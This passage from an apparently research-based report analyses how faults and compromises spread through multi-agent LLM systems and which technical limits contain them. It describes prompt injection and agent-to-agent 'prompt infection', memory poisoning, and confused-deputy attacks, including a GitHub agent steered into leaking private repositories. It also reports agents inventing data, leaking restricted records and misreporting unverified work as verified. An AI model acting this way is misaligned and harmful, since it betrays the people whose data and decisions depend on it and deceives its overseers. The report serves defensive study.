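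With a 40% chance of compromise, by contrast, the three modules are worth 60 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.4 = 20. S and R could save 30 without A, so a division of 20 can give them that much only if A's share is negative. The core is therefore empty, even though the original game was convex. A suitable theory would need a second value table for groups with a compromised member, and the company can't fill it in reliably because an attacker chooses the entries.

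### Why specialists cannot outvote a bad member

A spare works well when a module stops. If the company runs two forecasters and each independently stops in 10% of weeks, both are missing in only 1% of weeks, and the expected value rises from 57 to 59.7. Bachrach, Savani and Shah study this kind of redundancy in *Cooperative Max Games and Agent Failures*, where several agents attempt the same task and extra attempts improve the best solution found. But somebody has to recognise the best solution. S can use the other forecaster when one is silent, but if the two disagree and one may be compromised, S cannot determine from the forecasts alone which to use.

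*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many members a group needs to reach agreement when some are faulty. In its example, generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. If the messages are oral, so that a general can misreport what another said, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group that must withstand f traitors therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members.

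Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three participants are too few to withstand one traitor, and the argument also applies to the delivery company. Suppose A announces whether Thursday will be busy, and S and R compare what they heard. A told S "busy", but R reports that A said "quiet". If R is misreporting A, S should follow A. If A told them different things, S and R need to settle on the same answer. S can't tell which has happened, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If S always follows what A told it, R will follow the same rule, and the two will disagree when A is the traitor.

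Adding a fourth member solves the problem, because the three that listen to A can exchange reports and take the majority. If one of them misreports, the other two outvote it. If A sends conflicting messages, the three honest listeners all have the same reports after the exchange and reach the same decision.

Engineers apply the same bound to replicas, which are copies of a program that all do the same job. If up to f replicas may be faulty, and a slow replica looks the same as a broken one, the system needs at least 3f + 1 replicas. With n replicas, it can't wait for more than n − f answers, because f replicas may never reply. The silent ones may only be slow, so f of the answers received may be false. The remaining n − 2f correct answers must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

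Fewer copies are enough if a trusted program collects every answer and sends the result to everyone. With forecasts of 1,000, 1,040 and 5,000 parcels, the middle value is 1,040, and one compromised forecaster can't push it outside the range of the other two. Digital signatures also reduce the number of copies needed, because R can then prove exactly what A sent, though not that A's forecast is correct.

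The delivery company has only one module for each job. S and R cannot outvote A on the number of parcels because neither of them forecasts parcels. Under the classical bound, the company would need four schedulers, four allocators and four forecasters to withstand one arbitrary fault in every job, or 12 modules instead of three. The copies would also have to fail independently. Four forecasters that use the same model and the same altered data will produce the same false figure, so a vote among them will not reveal the error.

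### Experiments with one bad agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one faulty agent harms a team. The study tested six existing systems on programming, tricky arithmetic, translation and judging which of two texts is better. Two systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. Two were flat, with agents exchanging messages as equals, and two were hierarchical, with a higher-level agent, such as a judge, assessing the others' work. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

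The researchers corrupted one agent at a time, without warning the others. In some runs, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept its role but introduced errors the others were unlikely to notice. These runs are the closer match to a compromised module. In other runs, they left the agent unchanged and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages with wrong ones. The table gives scores out of 100.

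| Structure | GPT-4o, no bad agent | GPT-4o, altered instructions | GPT-4o, inserted errors | Average drop, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |

The drops are in points, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. The 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems in the paper's conclusion are the GPT-3.5 drops as a share of the original score.

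Teams without a bad agent scored about 5 points more than a single agent (4.8 with GPT-3.5 and 5.3 with GPT-4o). A bad agent cancelled this average gain in hierarchical teams and lowered the score of linear teams by almost five times as much. By the same calculation as for the delivery company, a linear team is worth using only if the chance of a bad agent is below 5/23.7, or about 21%. The limit is about 48% for flat teams and 91% for hierarchical ones.

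These limits assume that the single agent never goes wrong. When Huang and colleagues corrupted a single GPT-3.5 agent, its score fell from 48.0 to 21.7 with altered instructions and to 31.7 with inserted errors. Every team structure with a bad agent did better than the corrupted single agent, probably because the other agents caught some of the mistakes. But a team has more members that can go wrong. If each agent has a 2% chance of being bad, a team of five has about a 10% chance of including at least one bad agent.

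The scores also can't represent a loss like the company's −40, because a failed task counts as zero whether the agent only gave a wrong answer or would have spent money on it. The experiment measures how much a team's success drops, and a real organisation would have to add the cost of acting on the errors.

#### Errors that look correct

The harm depended on whether the other agents could recognise the error. In the programming task with GPT-3.5, the average score across the six systems was 64.7 without errors. It fell to 47.8 when the researchers inserted syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, and to 39.2 when they inserted valid code that did the wrong thing. One linear system ran its code as a check. Its score barely changed with syntax errors (76.2 to 75.6) but fell to 40.9 with valid code that did the wrong thing.

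Frequent small errors did more harm than occasional large ones. When 20% of the bad agent's messages contained errors, and 20% of the lines in those messages were wrong, the average was 60.6. Raising only the share of wrong lines to 60% lowered the average to 53.8, and raising only the share of messages with errors to 60% lowered it to 47.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other agents notice a message full of errors and ask for a correction.

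Reassuring language could hide an error. In one example, a program meant to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero gave the wrong answer. The reviewing agent noticed the bug at first, but approved the same faulty line when it came back with a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected.

Altered instructions also did more harm with the stronger model. The average drop was 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, while inserted errors caused a slightly smaller drop with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from altered instructions to GPT-4o's greater ability to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable module will be safer once compromised.

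#### Planners and other roles

A bad agent did more harm if it directed the others. One flat programming system scored 29.3 when altered instructions were given to the agent that wrote the code, and 25.3 when they were given to the agent that directed it. A linear system scored 26.8 with a bad engineer and 22.0 with a bad product manager. Each difference is seven or eight of the 164 problems, so chance could account for some of it.

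The difference was larger in a test with two bad agents. The team had a planner, a critic and a solver, and the solver already had bad instructions. Altering the critic's instructions as well lowered accuracy on the 50 arithmetic questions from 16% to 14% (seven correct answers), while altering the planner's lowered it to 2% (one correct answer). When the researchers inserted errors into messages instead, accuracy was 14% with a bad critic and 12% with a bad planner, a difference of one question.

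This evidence suggests that an orchestrator deserves more protection than any of the workers it directs. The delivery company has no orchestrator, but A's forecast has a similar role because both S and R build their plans on it.

#### Errors that improved the result

Inserted errors sometimes raised a team's score. The largest improvement was 12.1%, in a debate system that used GPT-3.5 to judge texts. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. An obvious error can prompt agents to recheck work that already contained a less obvious one. For example, after an agent objected to a mistake inserted into a Fibonacci program, the rewritten code fixed both that mistake and an older one that no agent had mentioned. An error can also disrupt a repetitive debate among copies of one model and lead them to consider other answers.

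The benefit came almost entirely from errors inserted into messages. Altered instructions raised the score in only one combination of system, model and task. This fits the explanation, because a hidden error does not prompt a recheck. A company could get the same benefit more safely by asking for a second check.

### Why studies disagree about the safest structure

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems. These also did best with Llama 3.1 70B, although with that model flat systems lost more than linear ones when the researchers inserted errors (40.2 points against 35.1). Two 2026 studies that appear to contradict the recommendation use different structures and different faults.

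*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that altered the messages between agents but not the agents. Messages went missing, arrived late, lost part of their content, carried false content or repeated old content. The tests covered 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair, and used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. After a message fault, flat workflows succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential and 3.2% for hierarchical workflows.

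The difference comes from one extra connection. In the sequential workflow, a worker gathers evidence and sends it through a verifier to the agent that makes the decision. The flat workflow keeps this route and adds a direct one, which carries a copy of the evidence made before the fault occurs. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor has one worker, whose evidence returns through one channel. When the evidence was lost at the handoff, the flat workflow succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two. When the fault occurred before the two routes separated, the difference was less than 0.7 points. The direct route therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage, and a hierarchy with a second route might do equally well.

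Huang and colleagues explain the success of their hierarchical systems in a similar way. Several agents did the same subtask, so the agent at the top had other versions of the answer to use when one was wrong. The supervisor in *When Messages Go Wrong* had no alternative versions, and this is the most important difference between the two arrangements, though both studies call them "hierarchical".

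Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied agents that all answer the same question, read some of the others' answers over three rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫ F(p) dp,

with the integral taken from p = 0 to p = 1. A group with a resilience of 0.8 keeps, on average over all error rates, 80% of its original accuracy. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them.

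The researchers trained a language model to design networks with a limited number of links. For ten agents and ten links, it produced a decentralised network in which every agent had the same number of connections. On difficult mathematics problems, groups with such networks and improved prompts had a resilience of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for groups from an earlier design method that tends to produce centralised networks. Random networks with improved prompts reached 0.79, so most of that gap may come from the prompts, and the evidence that even connections are safer is modest.

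The location of the fault may explain why *ResMAS* favours decentralised networks while Huang and colleagues favour a leader. In Huang and colleagues' main tests of hierarchical systems, the bad agent was a debater or a problem solver, and the judge or critic that produced the final result was sound. In *ResMAS*, any agent could fail in any round, including a central one whose answer many others read. The greater harm that Huang and colleagues found from a bad planner is consistent with this explanation.

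| Study | What goes wrong | Structure that did best | What the group falls back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes errors | Hierarchical | Other agents' versions of the same work |
| *ResMAS* | Any agent may answer at random | Many links, evenly spread | The votes of other agents |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | A message is lost or altered | Flat | A copy sent by another route |

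The high resilience in *ResMAS* also depends on the errors being random. If six of ten agents give random answers to a mathematics problem, their answers will probably all differ, and the four correct answers will win the vote. But if an attacker steers all six towards the same wrong answer, that answer will win by six votes to four.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 20.7% of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning that the workflow continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was zero when the evidence was late or entirely missing, 26.3% when it was false and 76.2% when it was incomplete. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence didn't support that answer, so the failure rates are higher than a count of wrong answers would be.

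A second route mainly removed the failures that were easy to notice. In a matched comparison, the sequential workflow failed in 94.6% of runs and the flat one in 32.1%, but their rates of silent failure were close, at 17.6% and 16.6% of runs. More than half of the flat workflow's failures were therefore silent. Switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

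For the delivery company, sending A's forecast to R by a second route would help if a message went missing, but not if A were compromised, because both routes would carry the same false figure. *When Messages Go Wrong* likewise reports that extra copies of corrupted evidence did not help, whereas a fresh observation could. To guard against a compromised A, R needs a figure that does not come from A, such as the parcel counts that depot staff record each morning.

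## How does a compromise pass from one module to the others?

Suppose an outsider changes the past parcel counts that the delivery company's analytics module (A) uses, so that its forecasts for the eastern district are 40% too low. The table shows how one forecast moves through the company.

| When | What happens | Why no module reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A forecasts 600 parcels for the east on Thursday. The true number will be 1,000. | The file has the usual format, and 600 is an ordinary figure for a quiet day. |
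| Tuesday | S rosters six drivers for the east instead of ten. | Six drivers are the cheapest way to deliver 600 parcels. |
| Wednesday | R sends four of the eastern depot's ten vans to the west. | The remaining six vans match the six drivers. |
| Thursday morning | The module that sends messages to customers tells all 1,000 to expect a delivery that day. | The roster and the van plan agree. |
| Thursday evening | Drivers have delivered 600 parcels, and 400 are still at the depot. | Depot staff can see the pile, but no module receives their reports. |
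| Friday | A adds Thursday's 600 deliveries to its data. | The forecast appears to have been exactly right. |

The last step can keep the error going after the outsider has left. A learns from deliveries, and the company delivered only 600 parcels because A had forecast 600. If A learned from orders instead, Friday's data would contradict the forecast.

S and R still work correctly in this example, but with a false figure. Once engineers restore A's data, including the records from the bad week, both will plan properly again. Other routes can change how the receiving module itself behaves, and then repairing A is not enough.

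### False data that modules accept as fact

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents correct a wrong answer from the first. For each of 673 multiple-choice questions, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models, and recorded the answer at every stage.

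The planner's error rate was the best predictor of failure. The planners gave 901 wrong answers in total and the pipelines ended with about 692, so the later stages removed a net 23% of the errors. Reid and colleagues cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The published repair rates, from 1.27% to 10.01%, seem to support this, but they appear to be shares of all questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly.

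How many errors the later stages removed depended on which model went first. They removed 61% of GPT-4o's errors when it was the planner on a set of exam questions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the three models, was the planner, wrong answers across all the questions rose from 190 to 199. Agents that know less about a subject than the first agent may be unable to correct its errors, and S and R are in that position when they receive A's forecast.

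Information can also become false gradually as it is passed on, with no attacker involved. Ma and colleagues tested this in the handoff workflow of their office simulation, where information about a discount passed through a summary, a customer database and a sales forecast before an agent wrote to the customer. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary left out the fact that the committee had not approved the discount, the database entry described the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the company had approved it.

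In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The first summary misstated the decision in only 3 of 146 cases, but it misrepresented how firm the information was in 137. At the next step, 43 of 150 database entries gave the wrong decision, turning an opinion that had lost its qualification into a fact about company policy.

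Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps in the chain caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. The other 36, plus two errors that apparently arose in the email itself, would account for the 38 misstatements.

### Instructions hidden in content

A false forecast changes what S does with its drivers but not S's objective. If S is an agent, a hidden instruction can change the objective too. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean outside text, such as an email or a web page, that the model follows as an instruction. An optimiser that accepts only numbers is not vulnerable to prompt injection, although false numbers can still distort its output.

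Suppose a customer writes a delivery note containing instructions for the company's software instead of the driver. The customer-message module reads the note and repeats it in a summary for S. Because the text now comes from a module that S relies on every day, S has less reason to treat it as suspect than if the customer had sent it directly. The customer-message module can pass on the instructions without following them.

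*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how malicious instructions spread between agents. Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that one compromised agent can pass such instructions to others, which they called "prompt infection". The instructions can include a command to forward them, so each new recipient becomes a source. Another line of work, CORBA, studied a pattern that spreads from agent to agent and blocks useful coordination. An attacker could use something similar to stop a coalition from working without stealing anything.

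Reid and colleagues also describe a possible variant in which each compromised agent rewords the instruction before passing it on, as some computer viruses alter their own code. A filter that looks for a known phrase would miss later versions.

Prompt injection attempts are common in at least one public place that agents read. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. A separate investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts on the site without logging in, so a post could become malicious after a company had checked it. The delivery company may not use Moltbook, but its modules read customer notes, supplier emails and web pages, which outsiders also write.

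### Errors stored in shared memory

A message affects the module that receives it, whereas an entry in shared memory can affect every module that reads it later. Suppose a compromised module changes the eastern depot's closing time in the shared table from 10 pm to 6 pm. S stops rostering evening drivers and R moves the evening vans elsewhere. Neither has received a message from the compromised module, so a search of their messages would not find the cause.

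Reid and colleagues report a case that began with an error, not an attack. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Four of them were organising an event in mid-2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed.

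Four agents searched for a list over four days, each for more than eight hours, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. One agent tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The error spread even though the agents came from different companies and used a mixture of models.

Shared memory also lets an attacker compromise a module weeks before the damage occurs. Jing and colleagues describe research on "Trojan Hippo", in which an attacker poisons an agent's memory and later uses the poisoned entry to extract data or gain control. They conclude that the damage is much harder to undo once a group shares memory. If the delivery company corrects the closing time after a month, engineers still have to find and fix every roster, van plan and forecast that used the wrong time.

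### The confused deputy

Delegation can extend a compromise to actions that the compromised module is not permitted to take. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, when it uses its permission on behalf of someone who lacks that permission. An outsider who controls S can do whatever S is allowed to do, and can also use S to trigger anything R will do when it receives a request from S, such as hiring vans. This can happen even when R is working exactly as its engineers intended.

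Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to that agent.

Ma and colleagues measured how often restricted information leaks between modules without any attacker. In their delegation workflow, a relay agent passed a request to a specialist that could read restricted records, then returned the specialist's answer to the requester. An inventory listed which fields each requester was allowed to see. Restricted information reached an unauthorised requester in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but did not ask in any run.

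The relay offered almost no protection. Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the relay passed it on in 70. The three exceptions all came from one model in one of the three subject areas. The relay never turned a safe answer into a disclosure, so every disclosure began with a specialist. All ten models failed at least once, at rates ranging from one run in nine to all nine.

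The personnel records suggest a possible cause. In the 30 runs involving them, pay never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21, as did information about whether an employee was on a performance plan or under watch. The specialists may have recognised pay as confidential in itself without checking the requester's rights. If so, they would fail to protect ordinary-looking information that a particular person was not allowed to see.

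A privileged module can also return more than the requester wanted. Ma and colleagues found an example when they ran their auditing agent on records from other researchers' experiments. One agent asked for an access token for a single service, and another with broader access looked up the passwords for every account. Passwords for nine services ended up in the shared record. A later step obtained the correct token, but the passwords stayed in the record, where any compromised module with access to it could read them.

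### Why modules accept bad input

When modules pass work to each other as free text, missing or altered information is hard to spot because almost any fluent sentence is acceptable input. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. Of these failures, 44.2% concerned system design, 32.3% misalignment between agents and 23.5% the checking of results. In one example of misalignment, a supervising agent repeatedly tried to log in to a phone service with an email address. The agent for that service had instructions stating that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong, and the supervisor did not ask why.

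People classified only some of the records, and a language model classified the rest. In a test, the model agreed well with human experts but missed 23% of the failures they had marked. The records come from older models, mainly GPT-4o, and from research tasks such as programming and mathematics. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what goes wrong in a company's own systems.

Barrak's comparison of plain and structured handoffs is weaker evidence against free text than it seems. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61% to 98% when the agents used a structured format. But Claude's answers as planner under that format were already about 96% correct before any handoff, so most of the gain must have another cause, perhaps the instructions to the first agent. On logic questions, the format usually changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Fixed fields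 can also distort meaning, since the decision in the discount workflow most often first went wrong at the customer database.

Modules built on the same underlying model have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Reid and colleagues cite, is a 2025 study of more than 350 models. It found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. If A makes a serious error in 10% of forecasts and a checker independently misses 10% of errors, 1% of forecasts contain an error that the checker misses. If the checker runs on the same model and shares half of A's mistakes, the figure is at least 5%. Copies of one model may also respond in the same way to a hidden instruction, so an attacker's wording that works on one module will probably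 work on others.

Modules may also abandon a correct answer when the others appear to agree on a different one. Reid and colleagues trace this to training that makes models agreeable to users, and cite experiments in which a range of leading models conformed to a majority. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from a forecasting task, where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. An attacker who controls a few agents can exploit this by making them argue confidently for the same false answer.

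Apparent agreement may come from a single source. If S and R both plan for 600 parcels, a budget module could count A, S and R as three modules supporting that figure, although S and R copied it from A. Ma and colleagues list this risk as "false corroboration from shared provenance" but did not test how often it occurs.

Even when every module checks its own input, the coalition may not check the final result against the original task. In another record that Ma and colleagues examined, an agent could not run a software test because a library was missing, and it included a predicted output in its message. The planner mistook the prediction for the actual output and declared the repair verified. In a second record, the task asked for a count of edits up to June 2023, but the final answer included edits up to 2025. Comparing the answer with the original request would have revealed the date error,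 but to discover that the test had not run, someone would have had to ask for evidence that it had.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same gap in a forecasting case, where later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied real evidence. In the delivery company, each module could meet its own target on Thursday morning while the company was about to leave 400 parcels behind. S had the right number of drivers for the forecast and R had the right number of vans for the drivers, but neither compared the plan with the actual orders.

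### Cases from company software

There is little public evidence from companies. Reid and colleagues point out that incident databases record harms only after they become public, and companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they find internally. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that compromises rarely spread.

Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which covers a 2026 security report by the technology company Cisco, describes a case involving an AI agent connected to GitHub, a service where developers store and discuss code. A malicious issue, which is a post about a software project, contained hidden instructions for the agent. The agent followed them and released data from private repositories. The case combines two of the routes above, because a hidden instruction steered the agent and the agent used its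 own access for someone who had no right to the data. The article calls the case "documented" but does not specify whether it was a researchers' demonstration or a real theft.

The same article describes a software package that imitated an email connection for AI systems and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Because the connecting software was itself malicious, the attacker did not need to manipulate a model. The article names no victims, so the scale of the harm is unclear.

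Neither case shows a compromise passing between a company's own modules. The article describes this only in a hypothetical scenario, where a compromised research agent hides instructions in its output and a financial agent then makes unintended trades. Researchers have demonstrated something similar to each step. The evidence that compromises can spread from agent to agent comes mainly from experiments.

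### More links, more routes

Extra links helped groups withstand lost messages in *When Messages Go Wrong* and random errors in *ResMAS*. But a link that carries forecasts may also carry false figures or hidden instructions. Jing and colleagues note that a network's structure, routing rules and use of shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

Adding links between two modules makes delivery more reliable but also makes a compromise more likely to spread. Suppose k links connect A to R, and each independently fails to deliver the forecast in 10% of weeks. R goes without a forecast only if all the links fail, which has a probability of 0.1ᵏ. Now suppose that A and R are both agents and that, when an outsider controls A, each link independently has a 10% chance of carrying an instruction that takes control of R. The probability that the outsider takes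 control of R is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

A missing forecast costs the company $30,000, as before. If a takeover of R costs $100,000 and A is compromised in 10% of weeks, the expected weekly cost in thousands of dollars is

30 × 0.1ᵏ + 0.1 × 100 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Links from A to R | Chance that R has no forecast | Chance that a compromised A takes over R | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $4,000 |
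| 2 | 1% | 19% | $2,200 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | $2,740 |

With these invented figures, the second link is worth adding but the third is not. The second prevents nine-tenths of the remaining missing forecasts, which leaves little for the third to prevent. Yet each link adds almost the same risk of a takeover. If A were compromised in only 1% of weeks, three links would be better than two.

The calculation probably overstates the danger of a duplicate link, because two copies of an instruction that reach the same model will often succeed or fail together. A link to a different module can be more dangerous, since the new recipient may have permissions that R lacks and may pass the instruction on. If ten modules all communicate directly, a compromised one can reach the other nine in a single step. In a one-way pipeline, it can reach only the modules after it, although a compromised first module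 can still reach all the rest.

The spread of a compromise depends as much on what the links between modules can carry as on how many links there are. A link that carries only one number can deliver a false forecast, while a link that carries free text and requests for action can also deliver a request to hire vans.

The receiving module can also check a message before passing it on. In the discount workflow, later steps stopped 60 of 96 errors, whereas the relay in the delegation workflow stopped only 3 of 73 disclosures. Both were extra stages between the original error and the person outside, so adding a stage does not guarantee protection. The added module needs something to check the message against, such as the committee's actual decision or the requester's permissions, and must check it before passing it on.

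## Which technical limits contain the damage, and what do they cost?

A technical limit is most reliable when it doesn't depend on a language model detecting that something is wrong. In the office simulation, a handbook alone did not keep the service agents within the $40 cap, but software can refuse a payment that would exceed it. This check can be in the software that turns a model's output into actions, or in the payment system behind it, and it applies regardless of what the model writes. But checks take time and sometimes block legitimate work, so a company has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm each check prevents.

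### Repairs to five simulated workflows

Ma and colleagues repaired all five workflows in which they had found failures. An auditing agent examined the record of a failed run from each workflow and identified the first step that broke the organisation's rule. A second agent changed the workflow, but was not allowed to replace the models, rewrite the task or alter the scoring. A third reviewed the change and could send it back. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times on new cases, using GPT-5.6 Sol.

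| Workflow | Repair | Runs with the original failure | Runs with other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer payments | One ledger checks every payment against the cap | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| Incident review | An independent check of the evidence before the official record | 0 of 20 | 8 |
| Discount handoffs | A stricter check before the email goes out | 3 of 20 | 12 |
| Delegated requests | The requester's permissions travel with the request | 0 of 20 | 1 |
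| Contract review | No signature without a legal review of that contract | 0 of 20 | 0 |

After the repairs, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 8.5%). For any single workflow, 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%. The paper compares the 3 failures with 44 in 100 runs before the repairs, but 44% is not a baseline rate because the researchers selected those records to include many failures.

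Audits of the new runs found 30 further problems. Ma and colleagues classed 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. A repair can therefore fix the failure that prompted it but leave others in place or create new ones. The audits may have missed some problems, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the agents, carried out the audits and judged most results that software could not score.

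### One ledger for a shared limit

The payments repair has the best evidence. In the run that prompted it, four agents, each acting within its own powers, paid the same customer a total of $54.99. After the repair, every payment had to pass through a single program, which stopped any payment that would take the customer's total for the quarter above $40. The program also stopped any payment that lacked a valid customer, quarter or authority.

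GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the cap in two of its six earlier runs. If its failure rate had stayed at one-third, the chance of 20 runs without a failure would be about 1 in 3,000. This control also doesn't rely on the agents' judgement, because they can't exceed the cap even if they don't know it exists.

The ledger has to handle payments one at a time. Suppose a customer has received $30 and two agents each request another $10 at once. If the program checks both requests against the same $30, it will approve both and the total will reach $50, even if that exceeds the limit. Handling payments in turn adds a short delay, and no agent can pay anyone while the ledger is down. Whoever controls the ledger also controls the limit, so the modules that spend money should not have permission to edit the ledger.

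A ledger that records only payments can miss an abuse. In several of the repaired runs, the finance agent rejected a request and another agent then approved it under its own authority. The total stayed below $40, but the rejection had no effect. To stop this, the ledger would also need to record refusals. For the delivery company, that would prevent S from asking a second module to hire a van after R has refused.

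### Permissions that travel with a request

The repair to the delegation workflow is meant to keep a specialist from acting as a confused deputy. In the original run, an employee named Alex asked about a project's budget. Alex was allowed to see six items, such as the project's owner and status, but the finance agent also returned four restricted ones, including a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910. The finance agent had received the question without any indication of who asked it.

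The repaired handoff has four required fields: who is asking, what the request concerns, which items that person may see, and the question. The system fills in the first two from its own session records and the third from the access policy, so the agent passing on the request can't invent them. If a field is missing, the finance agent doesn't start. In one of the new runs, the system rejected three incomplete requests. The assistant then told the employee that the budget allocation was pending, based on information from a public directory.

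After the repair, no restricted item reached the requester in 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, had disclosed restricted information in six of its nine runs before the repair, so the repair probably reduced disclosures. It is less clear whether the repair made the answers less useful. All 20 counted as responses to the task, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to count.

The repair also leaves the finance agent able to read the full record, and it relies on an instruction to return only the permitted items, which a compromised agent could ignore. In the simulation's stricter setting, the database tool withholds every item the requester may not see. That would protect the data even from a compromised specialist, but the specialist could then no longer use restricted facts to work out a harmless answer.

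Searching outgoing messages for secrets is a weaker alternative, because agents paraphrase them. In the 90 original runs, Ma and colleagues planted unique markers in the restricted items. A search for the exact markers found 32 of the 70 disclosures. A list of telltale phrases found 64 and raised no false alarms in the 20 clean runs, but the people who wrote it knew in advance which facts might leak.

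### Separate memory and credentials

Permissions in a request are of little use if a module can obtain another module's password or edit the records that others rely on. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory, separating privileges and monitoring how agents are connected may be more durable than filtering prompts. They base this judgement on the research they survey and do not report a measured effect.

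The reasoning is sound for the depot table that S and R share. If every module can read the opening hours but only the depot managers' system can change them, a compromised module can't make the eastern depot appear to close at six. Separate credentials work the same way. If S has its own login with no access to van hire, an outsider who steals it can change rosters but can't hire vans directly. Passwords left in a shared record, as in the earlier case, would defeat this separation.

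Separation takes engineering time, and it can also remove the gain from pooling. If the company cut S and R off from the forecast, their joint savings would drop from $60,000 to $30,000 a week. If it let them read the forecast but not change A's data, it would keep the gain and still stop a compromised S from altering the parcel counts. This would not help if the forecast was already false.

### Required fields in a handoff

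Structured handoffs prevent omissions, such as the missing departure airport in the travel-booking example, but a handoff form can also leave out something important. In the contract workflow, the summary template had no field for the reviewer's identity, and the approving agent learned it in only 9 of 240 runs.

Adding fields does not always help. Ma and colleagues ran the discount workflow 30 times under each of several conditions. One condition added four approval fields to the customer database. Another kept the original fields but told agents to use the less definite version when two records disagreed. A third removed the deadline pressure.

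| Condition | Correct email | Misleading email | No email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Extra approval fields | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Less definite version prevails | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| No deadline pressure | 8 | 5 | 17 |

With the extra fields, agents sent more emails and contacted the pricing committee less often than in any other condition. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as proof of approval. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer form is safer.

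The rule for disagreements looks more promising because it reduced misleading emails without reducing the number sent. Removing the deadline reduced misleading emails just as much, but left more than half of the customers without an email. Across all conditions, the database and the deal summary disagreed in 50 runs, and the agent that combined them chose the more definite version in 41 of those.

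The later repair of this workflow was the least successful of the five. It made the sales agent check that unfinished approvals were not described as complete, but 3 of 20 emails (15%) were still wrong, about the same rate as GPT-5.6 Terra's 2 in 15 without the repair. In the remaining failures, an outdated summary had replaced a genuine decision, or an earlier record had wrongly listed an unapproved discount as approved. Ma and colleagues conclude that the workflow needs one authoritative, dated record of the decision, which every other document must match.

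Required fields also don't protect against false data, because a compromised A can still complete the fields for district, date and number of parcels.

### Evidence before a result becomes official

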